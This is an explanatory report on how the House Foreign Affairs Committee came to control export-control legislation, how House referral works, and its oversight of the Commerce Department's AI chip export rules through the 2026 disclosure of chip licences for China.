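# The House Foreign Affairs Committee's jurisdiction over export controls and AI chips

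## What the committee controls and how it came to control it

The House Foreign Affairs Committee deals with diplomacy, foreign aid and declarations of war in the US House of Representatives. It also writes the House's bills on export controls, the rules that forbid companies to send certain goods, software or technology abroad or require them to get a government licence first. This work includes the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), under which the Commerce Department decides which AI chips American companies may sell to China and other countries.

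House Rule X lists the subjects over which each standing committee has legislative jurisdiction, meaning the right to receive bills on them and report those bills to the full House. Section 723 of the current House rules manual lists seventeen subjects for Foreign Affairs. The fourth is "Export controls, including nonproliferation of nuclear technology and nuclear hardware." Others include foreign loans, international economic policy and trading with the enemy. The export controls entry doesn't mention computers, chips or the Commerce Department, but it covers the whole subject, so AI chips fell under it without any change to the rule.

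### Dual-use controls and arms exports

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and Congress has handed part of that power to the executive branch by statute. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2021) explains that Congress has limited exports through bans and quantity restrictions because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

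Export controls have two main tracks. The State Department licenses weapons and military equipment on the US Munitions List under the Arms Export Control Act. The Commerce Department licenses dual-use items, meaning products and technologies with both civilian and military uses. Advanced AI chips are dual-use because the same processor can train a commercial chatbot or run simulations for a weapons laboratory. Commerce also licenses some defence articles, and the Treasury administers a third set of restrictions under economic sanctions.

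Within Commerce, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the dual-use rules, decides licences and enforces them. An exporter first checks its product against the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of technical specifications. Whether the product needs a licence depends on what it is, which country it is going to and who will receive it. The recipient test uses the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations to which listed exports need a licence. If the exporter needs a licence, it applies to BIS, which refers applications to other agencies, mainly the Defense Department. A dispute procedure settles disagreements among the agencies.

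All of this assumes that officials can tell a civilian buyer from a military one. According to a separate Congressional Research Service brief, some experts believe that China's programme of "military-civil fusion", which draws commercial technology into military development, undermines that assumption. Telling the buyers apart is especially hard when a cloud company and an army would use a chip in the same way.

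### From Banking to Foreign Affairs

The Foreign Affairs Committee dates from 1822, but for most of its history it had no jurisdiction over export controls. The modern controls began in 1940, when Congress let the President restrict exports of military equipment, and wartime legislation extended them to civilian goods. Congress kept the controls after the war because lawmakers feared that unrestricted sales would raise prices at home. Europe and East Asia had lost much of their industry and farming, and foreign buyers wanted American goods. Because price control was the responsibility of the banking committees, the Committee on Banking and Currency in each chamber handled the export control law.

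The Export Control Act of 1949 let the President restrict exports to protect the domestic economy from shortages, as before, and now also to further foreign policy or guard national security. In practice the two Cold War purposes came to dominate, and the Act worked almost as an embargo on the Soviet bloc. Congress renewed it with few changes until 1969, when it passed the more permissive Export Administration Act. The House Banking and Currency Committee kept jurisdiction throughout, although in the early 1960s the House also set up a temporary Select Committee on Export Control, whose *Investigation and study of the administration, operation, and enforcement* of the 1949 Act appeared in 1962.

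The transfer came out of a wider attempt to reorganise the House. In January 1973 the House created a select committee of five Democrats and five Republicans under Richard Bolling, a Missouri Democrat, to redraw the committee system for the first time since 1946. Its December 1973 draft proposed changes to 16 of the 21 standing committees. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reorganization of the House of Representatives* (2003), Foreign Affairs stood to gain trade and tariffs from Ways and Means, international trade from Banking and Currency, most of the food aid programme from Agriculture, and a share of foreign intelligence. The Time article *The Struggle to Reform the House* described Foreign Affairs as a committee that had "never held real power" and that the plan would greatly strengthen. Its existing influence rested largely on authorising foreign economic and military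 aid, according to the National Archives' *Legislative Branch*.

Chairmen who stood to lose jurisdiction fought Bolling's plan. House Democrats then produced a milder version under Julia Butler Hansen of Washington, which left most jurisdictions unchanged. On 8 October 1974 the House chose it over Bolling's by 203 votes to 165. The amended resolution, H. Res. 988, passed by 359 to 7 and took effect on 3 January 1975. Ways and Means kept tariffs, but export controls still moved to Foreign Affairs.

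According to the rules manual, Foreign Affairs received export controls and international economic policy from Banking and Currency, trading with the enemy from Interstate and Foreign Commerce, and most international commodity agreements from Agriculture. In exchange, it gave up international financial and monetary organisations, such as the International Monetary Fund, to Banking and Currency, and international fishing agreements to the committee for merchant shipping. Foreign Affairs could then write the law on what Americans may export, but it had no comparable power over import tariffs.

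It is harder to establish why the House moved export controls in particular. The Congressional Research Service's history lists "international trade and export controls" among Banking's old subjects but gives no specific argument for the move. Time reported that the reformers' general aims were to have one committee for each area of concern and to reduce duplication. A natural guess is that a tool used mainly against the Soviet bloc looked more like foreign policy than banking. The timing complicates that guess, because Congress renewed the law with domestic prices in mind shortly before Foreign Affairs took it over. The 1969 Act had expired on 30 September 1974, and on 10 October, two days after the committee reform passed, the House voted 332 to 43 for a bill to renew it. The summary in Voteview's *93rd Congress > House > Vote 981* (1974) is mostly about shortages and inflation. The bill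 made it easier to restrict exports when foreign demand was high, and required Commerce to monitor exports that might be raising prices at home.

*Intended Consequences*, a study of the 1975 changes, found that the reforms as a whole improved policy coordination and information sharing, whereas political scientists have often explained committee jurisdictions as the outcome of turf wars. The finding fits the reformers' stated aims, but because it covers the whole package, it doesn't show why any particular item was included.

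Vote Smart's *Legislative Committees* lists export controls in the Senate as still belonging to the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs. A House bill on chip exports therefore starts in Foreign Affairs and, if the House passes it, normally goes to Senate Banking. The last addition to Foreign Affairs' jurisdiction over export controls came in January 1977, when the House took legislative power away from the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and divided its subjects. Foreign Affairs gained nonproliferation of nuclear technology and agreements on nuclear exports.

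### The emergency powers law and the 1979 Act

The committee, which was called International Relations from 1975 to 1979 and again from 1995 to 2007, soon used its new jurisdiction over trading with the enemy for its first large project. Section 5(b) of the Trading With the Enemy Act of 1917 had come to give Presidents broad economic powers in emergencies. In the spring of 1977, the trade subcommittee held five days of hearings on emergency economic controls, and the full committee reported a bill whose second title became the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA).

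IEEPA lets a President who has declared a national emergency regulate a wide range of foreign transactions. The House Committee on International Relations (1977) described the new powers as narrower than those of section 5(b) and subject to procedural limits. A third title of the bill moved the authority over foreign goods and technology exported by the overseas subsidiaries of American companies from the 1917 law to the Export Administration Act. The committee could handle both statutes in one bill because the 1974 reform had given it jurisdiction over both subjects.

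Two years later the committee rewrote the Export Administration Act. In March 1979 its trade subcommittee heard from witnesses including J. Kenneth Fasick of the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, which had recently issued two reports on the subject (*Administration of Export Controls*, 1979). Jonathan Bingham, a New York Democrat, sponsored the House bill, which combined many bills introduced to the subcommittee, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Export Administration Act*. The resulting Export Administration Act of 1979 remained the framework for dual-use licensing after the Cold War ended.

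The committee also tried to decide individual cases by statute. It voted 17 to 11 for a Bingham amendment to restore export curbs on Iraq and South Africa that the Reagan administration had lifted. JTA's *State Department Opposed to Reinstating Curbs on Iraq* reports the department's objection that fixing controls by legislation reduced its flexibility to respond to events. Controls set by statute can bind an administration that would prefer to allow the exports, but they are slow to change.

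### Three decades of lapses

The 1979 Act had an expiry date, and after 1989 Congress could not agree on a replacement, so it passed short extensions. When those ran out, Presidents declared emergencies and kept the licensing system running under IEEPA. The dates in the table come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Export Administration Act* (2010) and its 2021 report.

| Period | Legal basis for dual-use export controls |
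|---|---|
| 1949–1969 | Export Control Act of 1949 |
| 1969–1979 | Export Administration Act of 1969, with renewals |
| 1979–1989 | Export Administration Act of 1979 |
| 1989–1994 | Short extensions of the 1979 Act, and IEEPA |
| August 1994 – November 2000 | IEEPA, through an executive order |
| November 2000 – August 2001 | The 1979 Act, revived by Congress |
| August 2001 – August 2018 | IEEPA, through a second executive order |
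| Since August 2018 | Export Control Reform Act |

For most of the years between 1994 and 2018, export controls stayed in force through a declared emergency, under a law that the committee had written to limit emergency powers. Companies still needed licences, but the Congressional Research Service reported in 2010 that critics on both sides of the debate thought the arrangement constrained the administration of the controls and left them open to legal challenge.

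The committee tried to restore a proper statute. In the autumn of 1991 it held hearings and a markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on it. In July 1996 the House passed a full rewrite, but the Senate Banking Committee held one hearing on it and went no further. In 2001 the Senate passed its own bill by 85 to 14, with the administration's support. The House committee took up a nearly identical text and added 35 amendments at a markup on 1 August. The Armed Services Committee amended it further the following March, and the bill never reached the House floor.

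The disagreement behind these failures was fairly stable. One camp held that controls cost American firms sales to foreign competitors who offered the same goods, and that a weaker industry would eventually weaken national security too. The other held that looser controls had already helped hostile states and that security had to come first. Each attempted rewrite forced the two camps to settle the whole question at once. The President could keep the emergency order in force just by renewing it each year, so failing to agree had few consequences.

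### What ECRA authorises

In 2018 the committee's chairman, Ed Royce, a California Republican, introduced the bill that ended the impasse. The President signed it into law on 13 August as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy law. *Export control reform 2.0* (2018), a client note by the law firm Hogan Lovells, described the bill as restoring a permanent statutory basis for export controls after nearly 20 years of executive orders. The NDAA also set new rules for screening foreign investment.

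ECRA repealed the 1979 Act and gives the President broad authority over dual-use exports, which BIS exercises through its regulations. Unlike every earlier export control statute, it has no expiry date. The authority also covers reexports, when a buyer sends a controlled item from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, when the item changes hands inside a foreign country. This coverage is important for chips because a processor sold lawfully in one country can end up with a different user or in another country.

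The Act also gives the executive branch some specific duties:

- The President must set up a process in which several agencies identify "emerging and foundational" technologies essential to national security, so that BIS can control them.
- The agencies must review the licence requirements for countries under a comprehensive US arms embargo, a group that includes China.
- Licensing procedures must assess what a proposed export would do to the US defence industrial base, and must examine foreign ownership interests in the recipient.

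Other provisions increased law enforcement powers, extended controls on Americans' activities to cover foreign military intelligence services, and set rules for giving licensing information to Congress.

Much of ECRA continued existing practice. Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018), another law firm's analysis, noted that it wrote long-standing BIS policies into law and did not require the agency to change its existing regulations, including its country-specific licence rules. The main new requirement was to identify emerging and foundational technologies. Congress set the purposes and the procedure and let the executive branch choose which products to control, at what level of performance and for which buyers. BIS could therefore restrict AI chips later by regulation, without a new statute, and it can loosen those restrictions the same way. To make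 a particular chip rule binding, Congress has to amend ECRA or pass a separate law.

In August 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee still claimed authority on its *Jurisdiction* page over "the administration of the Export Administration Act" and did not mention ECRA, its more recent legislation. The outdated wording has no legal effect because the committee's power comes from Rule X, which assigns it export controls as a subject, whatever statute is in force.

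## Working out which House committee a proposal belongs to

Rule X assigns subjects to committees, so Foreign Affairs doesn't have jurisdiction over everything BIS does. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the House* explains that the rule's entries generally describe broad policy areas, not departments, agencies or programmes. BIS also ranks defence orders, investigates imports and restricts foreign technology inside the United States, and bills on those subjects can go to other committees.

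### How a bill reaches its committee

When a member introduces a bill, House rules require the Speaker to refer it, as far as feasible, to every committee with jurisdiction over any of its provisions. In practice the House Parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, makes the referral for the Speaker by comparing the bill's text with Rule X. If one committee's subjects cover the whole bill, that committee receives it alone. Otherwise the Speaker names a primary committee for the main subject and one or more additional committees. Each receives the entire bill but may act only on the provisions within its jurisdiction.

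Before 1975 a bill could go to only one committee, even if it dealt with several committees' subjects. The 1974 resolution that gave Foreign Affairs export controls also allowed the Speaker to refer a bill to several committees on equal terms. Speaker O'Neill began naming a primary committee in 1983, and the House made this compulsory in 1995. Since 2003 the Speaker has been able to refer a bill without naming a primary committee in "extraordinary circumstances". According to the Congressional Research Service, this had happened only three times by March 2020, always for legislation on Medicare's prescription drug benefit.

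The primary committee has much more power over a bill than an additional committee does. It can usually stop the bill by doing nothing, because the Speaker rarely gives it a deadline and the House usually defers to its decision on whether to report the bill. Additional committees typically get a deadline once the primary committee has reported, and automatically lose the bill if they miss it, so they can only delay the bill.

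A referral also sets a precedent for later bills of the same type. Even a mistaken referral of a public bill gives the committee jurisdiction if nobody corrects the error. Once a bill becomes law, the House presumes that amendments to that law belong to the committee that originated it. A member who writes a proposal as an amendment to ECRA can therefore expect it to go to Foreign Affairs.

*Resolving House Committee Jurisdictional Disputes* (Oleszek, 2007) describes members and their staff meeting privately with the Parliamentarian before introducing a bill, then choosing wording that will send it to a sympathetic committee. A member who wanted the Judiciary Committee to handle a telecommunications bill could draft it as an amendment to the Sherman Antitrust Act, while one who preferred Energy and Commerce for an internet bill could amend the Telecommunications Act of 1996.

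If a committee thinks the Parliamentarian got a referral wrong, the House can re-refer the bill, nearly always by unanimous consent. A committee can also authorise a motion to re-refer the bill, which the House decides without debate, but Oleszek notes that members rarely do this. Committees more often negotiate. In 2007 Foreign Affairs reported the Iran Counter-Proliferation Act, which the Speaker had also referred to several other committees. The chair of Financial Services sent a "waiver" letter giving up the committee's turn so that the bill could reach the floor sooner. The chair wrote that this should not prejudice the committee's claim to similar bills, and asked for seats in any negotiations with the Senate. Committees that expect repeated disputes sometimes sign a memorandum on the boundary between them, although it can't override Rule X.

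### What BIS does, function by function

| BIS function | Legal basis | House committee |
|---|---|---|
| Export licences and the Entity List | ECRA | Foreign Affairs |
| Priority for defence orders | Defense Production Act of 1950 | Financial Services |
| Investigations of imports that may threaten national security | Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 | Ways and Means |
| Restrictions on foreign technology in US supply chains | IEEPA, through a 2019 executive order | Contested, mainly between Foreign Affairs and Energy and Commerce |

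Export licensing is the simple case, because "Export controls" is an entry in the Foreign Affairs list. The Defense Production Act lets the government require a manufacturer to fill a defence order before its commercial ones. BIS runs this system for industrial goods, including chips. The House rules manual lists "defense production" in the second entry for Financial Services, alongside economic stabilisation and price control.

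Section 232 lets the President "adjust the imports" of a product, usually with a tariff, if the Commerce Secretary finds that they threaten national security. Ways and Means has jurisdiction over "Revenue measures generally", and the Speaker has a published policy on referring bills that contain a tax or tariff to that committee. Commerce opened a section 232 investigation of semiconductors in April 2025, so one of its bureaus was both examining chip imports and licensing chip exports, under laws that belong to different House committees.

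The supply-chain rules are harder to place. BIS can forbid transactions in the United States that involve communications or information technology from a foreign adversary, and in 2024 it used this authority to ban sales of the Russian firm Kaspersky's antivirus software. Nothing leaves the country in such a case, so the export controls entry doesn't obviously apply. Foreign Affairs can argue that the authority comes from IEEPA, which it wrote, while Energy and Commerce can cite its own entries on commerce and communications. In March 2023 Foreign Affairs approved a bill aimed at the Chinese-owned app TikTok that would have changed IEEPA. A year later Energy and Commerce approved a TikTok bill that set a stand-alone rule for apps controlled by foreign adversaries, and that bill became law.

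### Financial Services and the control of investment

The 1974 resolution also gave the banking committee, now Financial Services, explicit jurisdiction over defence production and international finance. Those two entries support its jurisdiction over investment screening, which Rule X doesn't list.

The government screens foreign investment through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of executive agencies chaired by the Treasury, not a committee of Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China*, CFIUS reviews a small subset of inbound investments, mostly mergers and acquisitions that could give a foreign owner control of an American business and raise security concerns. The CFIUS statute is a section of the Defense Production Act, so a bill to amend it naturally goes to Financial Services.

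In 2018 the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA) extended CFIUS's authority to some investments that don't give the investor control and to property near sensitive sites. Congress passed it in the same defence law as ECRA, and the two statutes depend on each other. The "emerging and foundational" technologies that agencies identify under ECRA also help determine which investments CFIUS examines. An early version of FIRRMA would also have had CFIUS review some technology transfers from American companies to foreign joint ventures, but Congress dropped that provision and left such transfers to export controls.

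After 2018, Foreign Affairs handled technology exports and Financial Services handled foreign investment in the United States. American investment abroad didn't clearly belong to either committee. An American fund that buys a stake in a Chinese AI company is making a financial transaction, but it may also provide expertise and contacts that help the company develop technology the United States won't export. President Biden acted before Congress did, issuing an executive order in August 2023 that restricted investment in advanced chips and certain kinds of AI in China. The Treasury's rule under that order took effect in January 2025.

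The chairmen of the two House committees, both Republicans, disagreed about how a statute should work. Michael McCaul of Foreign Affairs wanted to regulate by sector, restricting investment in any Chinese company working on a listed technology. Patrick McHenry of Financial Services preferred sanctions on named companies. Investors can check a name against a list, and the Treasury already had an office that ran such lists. McHenry's side argued that a sector rule would leave investors unsure which companies it covered and would require a new bureaucracy to answer their questions. Supporters of the sector approach replied that a list covers only companies the government has already identified, and that those companies can reorganise to avoid it.

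Export controls offer some evidence on both methods. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) says that Huawei, which was on the Entity List, sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020 and reportedly moved research teams and advanced technology to it. BIS didn't list Honor, which resumed working with American companies. This supports McCaul's objection to lists. But a sector rule needs technical definitions, and companies can also design products that fall outside them. After BIS restricted Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips in 2022, Nvidia reduced the speed of the connections between processors and sold the modified versions in China.

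The disagreement helped keep outbound investment rules out of the defence law for 2024, even though the Senate had voted 91 to 6 in July 2023 for a requirement to notify the government of such investments. A spending package in December 2024 included a compromise that used both methods, but congressional leaders removed the compromise when the package collapsed.

In December 2025 Congress enacted the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act, in the defence law for 2026. According to the law firm Covington (2025), the act writes the existing Treasury rule into statute and modestly expands it. The rule follows the sector method, banning some transactions and requiring investors to report others, and the act adds powers to impose sanctions. The act therefore uses both McCaul's and McHenry's methods, but it keeps the programme at the Treasury. It authorises $150 million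 a year for the programme over two years, which the law firm Clifford Chance (2025) compared with a CFIUS budget of about $45 million in fiscal year 2025. Financial Services had also kept working on the subject, with a subcommittee hearing in July 2025 on *U.S. Policy on Investment Security* (2025).

### Energy and Commerce and domestic AI rules

Energy and Commerce's claim to AI rests mostly on three entries in Rule X: "Interstate and foreign commerce generally", "Regulation of interstate and foreign communications", and "Consumer affairs and consumer protection". Read alone, "foreign commerce" would include selling chips to China. The more specific entry on export controls assigns that subject to Foreign Affairs, but some overlap remains. Oleszek cites foreign commerce, international economic policy and reciprocal trade agreements as an example of related subjects that the House has divided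 among three committees without clear boundaries.

Rules on how a company must test an AI model, what it must disclose and when it may release the model apply to business conducted in the United States. They don't depend on anything crossing a border, so Foreign Affairs has no obvious jurisdiction over them. In March 2026, for example, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act went only to Energy and Commerce (Legisletter, *H.R. 8094*, 2026).

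Which committee a bill belongs to depends on the activity it regulates, so bills about the same technology can go to different committees. In January 2025 BIS issued a rule, since rescinded, that restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed AI models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. A bill to restore those limits would belong to Foreign Affairs, while a bill requiring developers to test the same models before releasing them in the United States would belong to Energy and Commerce.

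### Five referrals

In December 2025 Brian Mast, who chairs Foreign Affairs, introduced *H.R. 6875*, which would order the head of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security to require licences for exporting certain integrated circuits. The Speaker referred it to Foreign Affairs alone. The bill directs a Commerce official, but its only subject is export licensing.

A Chinese company can use a controlled chip without importing it, by renting time on a computer in another country. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced *H.R. 2683* (2025) in April 2025 to control this remote access. Energy and Commerce might have had a claim to the bill, because cloud computing is a service delivered over communications networks. But Lawler wrote it as a change to the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), and it went only to Foreign Affairs. The text in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access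 Security Act* (2026), from the January 2026 floor debate, still described the bill's purpose as controlling remote access "under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018".

**An outbound investment bill.** Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican on Financial Services, introduced *H.R. 10559* at the end of the 2023–2024 Congress. It combined sanctions on certain Chinese persons with bans and reporting requirements for American investment in China. The Speaker made Foreign Affairs the primary committee and Financial Services an additional one, probably because of the sanctions. Sanctions on foreigners normally rest on IEEPA and fall under the Foreign Affairs entries on foreign relations and trading with the enemy. If so, Financial Services' preference for sanctions strengthened the other committee's claim. In the Senate, the *Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act of 2025* (2025) also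 combined sanctions with investment rules, but the question didn't arise because the Banking Committee, which received the bill, handles both export controls and finance there.

In August 2025 BIS approved sales to China of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 chips on terms that would give the US government 15% of the proceeds. ECRA forbids any fee "in connection with" an application for an export licence, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. In a letter that September, published by the Office of Rep. Linda Sánchez (2025), members of Congress argued that the constitutional ban allowed no exceptions. In November Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, introduced the *BIS License Fee Prohibition Act* (2025), which would stop the government from keeping such a fee and make it repay the licence holder. The Speaker sent the bill to Foreign Affairs alone. According to the Office of Rep.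 Sydney Kamlager-Dove's *Kamlager-Dove, Krishnamoorthi Introduce Legislation to Stop Trump's Illegal Pay-to-Play Scheme* (2025), the bill would give the government a way to enforce existing prohibitions.

The administration then turned the charge into a tariff. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes the arrangement for Nvidia's more powerful H200 and similar chips. A January 2026 BIS rule lets companies apply for case-by-case approval to sell them to China, but an independent laboratory in the United States must test them first. The chips are made in Taiwan, so they have to enter the United States for testing, and a 25% tariff under section 232 applies when they do.

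It is debatable whether this is lawful. The tariff exempts chips for American data centres, research, consumer products and several other uses, and it is unclear whether it would apply to any chips that stay in the country. Opponents can therefore call it a licence fee collected at the border. Defenders can answer that it might apply to some chips for domestic use and wouldn't apply to chips made in the United States and sold to China. No court appears to have interpreted ECRA's ban on fees. Under the ban on export taxes, the Supreme Court has struck down taxes on shipping documents and insurance for exports, but it upheld a general income tax on a company that mainly exported.

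The change split one policy between two House committees. A bill to repeal the tariff or narrow section 232 would go to Ways and Means, while Foreign Affairs would handle changes to the licence rule. Kamlager-Dove's bill covers fees collected "in connection with an export license", which is much the same as the disputed phrase in ECRA, and whether the bill would apply to the tariff depends on how that phrase is read.

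**A frontier AI regulator.** In July 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would have the Commerce Department oversee developers of the most advanced AI models. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, and the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders when there is an imminent risk of catastrophe. The bill's first line gives its purpose as oversight of frontier AI "in interstate and foreign commerce", wording that closely follows the Energy and Commerce entry in Rule X.

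H.R. 9925 was referred to Energy and Commerce and, in addition, to Science, Space, and Technology (PolicySoup, *H.R. 9925 (119th)*, 2026). The Science Committee may have received part of the bill because it has had jurisdiction over the federal standards bureau since 1958. Foreign Affairs received no part, although the Commerce Department, which would enforce the bill, also licenses chip exports. In September, Trahan was still urging Energy and Commerce to take the bill up (Whitford, *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*, 2026). If the bill's sponsors added limits on sending model weights abroad, Foreign Affairs would have grounds to ask for a referral too.

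## Overseeing the Bureau of Industry and Security since the 2022 chip controls

On 7 October 2022 BIS restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and of the equipment for making advanced chips. It issued the restrictions as regulations under ECRA, so Congress never voted on them. The restrictions became the main American instrument of AI policy towards China, and the Foreign Affairs Committee became responsible for overseeing them.

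### What the October 2022 rules restricted

A chip needed a licence for China if it met two thresholds. Its computing power, calculated as its speed in trillions of operations per second times the number of bits in each number it handled, had to reach 4,800. It also had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI models, scored about 5,000 and exchanged data at 600 gigabytes per second. The A800, the version Nvidia modified for China, exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second and so needed no licence. A year later, BIS dropped the data-exchange test and added a test of computing power relative to the chip's area.

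BIS reviewed licence applications for China under a "presumption of denial", meaning it would normally refuse them. The equipment rules applied to Chinese factories making processors of the 14- or 16-nanometre generation or newer, or comparably advanced memory chips. They also required Americans to get a licence before helping such factories.

Congress is one of the few outside checks on BIS's export rules. ECRA exempts BIS's work from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally requires agencies to take public comments before issuing a rule and lets companies challenge the rule in court. BIS phased in the October 2022 rules over two weeks, before the comment period had closed. ECRA requires the President to give Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking advance notice of any proposed change to the export regulations and explain the reasons, but neither committee can block the change.

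### McCaul's 90-day review

Four days before BIS issued the chip rules, Michael McCaul, then the ranking member (the committee's senior minority member), promised a 90-day review of the agency if Republicans won the House. Export Compliance Daily's *House Foreign Affairs to Initiate Oversight Review of BIS If Republicans Flip House* quotes him saying BIS had "never had any real oversight". He wanted to know why BIS was slow to control emerging technologies and whether another agency should take over export controls.

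The Republicans won, McCaul became chairman in January 2023, and the committee published its report on 7 December. Much of its case rests on licensing statistics. Two lawyers at the firm Kelley Drye, McClafferty and Mince, in *House 90-Day Review Report* (2023), summarised the main findings and recommendations:

- In 2020 nearly all exports to China of items on the Commerce Control List went without a licence, and BIS approved the overwhelming majority of the applications it did receive. The committee wanted a policy of denial for every item controlled for national security reasons.
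- BIS approved $60 billion of licences for sales to Huawei in about six months, although Huawei was on the Entity List. The committee wanted a "presumption of denial" to mean refusal in essentially every case.
- Decisions without consensus in the Operating Committee, where agencies take their disagreements over licences, rose by 60 percent over fiscal years 2017 to 2019. Commerce both chairs that body and sits on it as a member, and the report proposed majority voting instead.
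- American officials could check on a shipment to China only within 180 days and with Beijing's approval, compared with up to five years in other countries. The committee wanted Commerce to renegotiate those terms or restrict exports further.
- Subsidiaries of companies on the Entity List could often still buy American goods. The report recommended extending the restrictions to them automatically, as the Treasury does for companies that sanctioned persons own by 50 percent or more.

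The share of unlicensed exports doesn't show that BIS has been lenient. Many entries on the Commerce Control List require a licence for only a few countries, so the rules allow some listed items to go to China without one. The committee would answer that the rules are too narrow, given how readily China's military draws on civilian technology. That is a reasonable argument about what the list should cover, but the share of unlicensed exports can't settle it.

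Approval rates can mislead because companies tend not to apply for licences they expect BIS to refuse. When McCaul published similar totals for Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC in 2021, BIS objected that approved licences don't necessarily lead to shipments and that the totals left out applications it had signalled it intended to deny, according to Export Compliance Daily. The statistics in the lawyers' summary also all predate the October 2022 rules, so they provide little evidence of how BIS enforced the chip controls.

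The finding about inspections is stronger than the statistics because it identifies a specific gap. A buyer can move a chip to another user after the 180 days.

The report was not binding, however, and BIS did not adopt a version of the 50 percent rule until September 2025, under a different administration. That November, it suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade truce with China.

### Hearings on the H200 rule

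In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. The H200 scores nearly 16,000 on the measure of computing power that BIS had capped at 4,800 in 2022. On 13 January 2026 BIS issued the implementing rule, which replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to a higher ceiling. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify for that review, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do not.

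The committee held a hearing the next day titled "Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party". The administration argued that conditions would make the sales safe. According to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026), the buyer must have export compliance procedures that include screening its own customers, in addition to the independent testing in the United States. The Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns in House* also reports a ban on military use and a cap on China's purchases at 50 percent of the amount sold in the United States. Officials had argued more generally that Chinese companies would otherwise buy from Huawei, and that this revenue would fund better Chinese chips.

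Chairman Mast, a Republican, opposed President Trump on Nvidia chip sales to China. He said that if Nvidia sold its chips freely to the Chinese Communist Party, "the CCP would likely overtake us in the ...". Nextgov reports that members and witnesses doubted China was about to take the lead in AI, but all warned that more American chips could speed up China's AI and military programmes.

Much of this disagreement depends on whether an H200 replaces a Chinese chip or adds to China's total supply. In a December 2025 letter to Commerce, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) argued that Chinese factories couldn't match Huawei's 910C chip at scale without illegal production abroad, and cited a report that Beijing was rationing the output of SMIC, its leading chipmaker. If Huawei can already sell every chip it can get made, American sales mostly add to China's computing power. The administration's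 argument is stronger over a longer period, because lost sales could reduce Huawei's investment in future chips.

At a later hearing, on 24 February, David Peters, the Commerce official in charge of export enforcement, told the committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, testified on 14 July (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026). He said that shipments had begun but that there had been "very few". Neither answer included how many chips BIS had approved, or for whom.

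### The right to see licence files

ECRA gives the committee a way to get that information. Section 1761(h), codified in the U.S. Code under *§ 4820. Enforcement*, requires BIS to keep licence applications, licences and related records from the public unless the Commerce Secretary decides releasing them is in the national interest. But the section does not authorise withholding information from Congress. BIS must make the records available to a committee or subcommittee "of appropriate jurisdiction" when its chairman or ranking member asks.

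The ranking member's right is unusual because the majority in the House normally controls hearings and subpoenas. Gregory Meeks, a New York Democrat and the committee's ranking member, used the right on 22 December 2025. He and Elizabeth Warren, the ranking member of Senate Banking, wrote to Kessler demanding information about the planned chip sales (Office of Congressman Gregory Meeks, 2025).

Neither the committee nor its members may disclose material that a company submitted in confidence "unless the full committee determines" that withholding it "is contrary to the national interest". A chairman acting alone can therefore request the files but can't lawfully release confidential ones, and neither can a subcommittee. The full committee doesn't need Commerce's consent to release them.

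### The disclosure of 19 November 2026

On 19 November 2026 Mast published licence data for Nvidia and AMD chips bound for China. Companies had asked to export 3.4 million chips, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, or about 26 percent, between December 2025 and May 2026. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, lists 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four were on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies.

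Licence applications are normally confidential, so the statute almost certainly required a decision by the full committee. It is less clear how the committee made that decision. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) credits Mast's "authorities" under ECRA and doesn't mention a vote. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that members voted that day to make the documents public, but gives no tally. If that report is right, the committee followed the procedure, and the press release credited the chairman with a power that belongs to the full committee.

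The data cover approvals, not deliveries. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped". Chris McGuire, a former US official, told Reuters that over 30 percent of the AI chips "sent to China" had gone to companies designated as military. The four companies made up about 31 percent of the total approved, but McGuire described the chips as already sent. The Pentagon also added some of the buyers to its list only after BIS had approved their licences, according to a Bloomberg Law report that Inquisitr cites.

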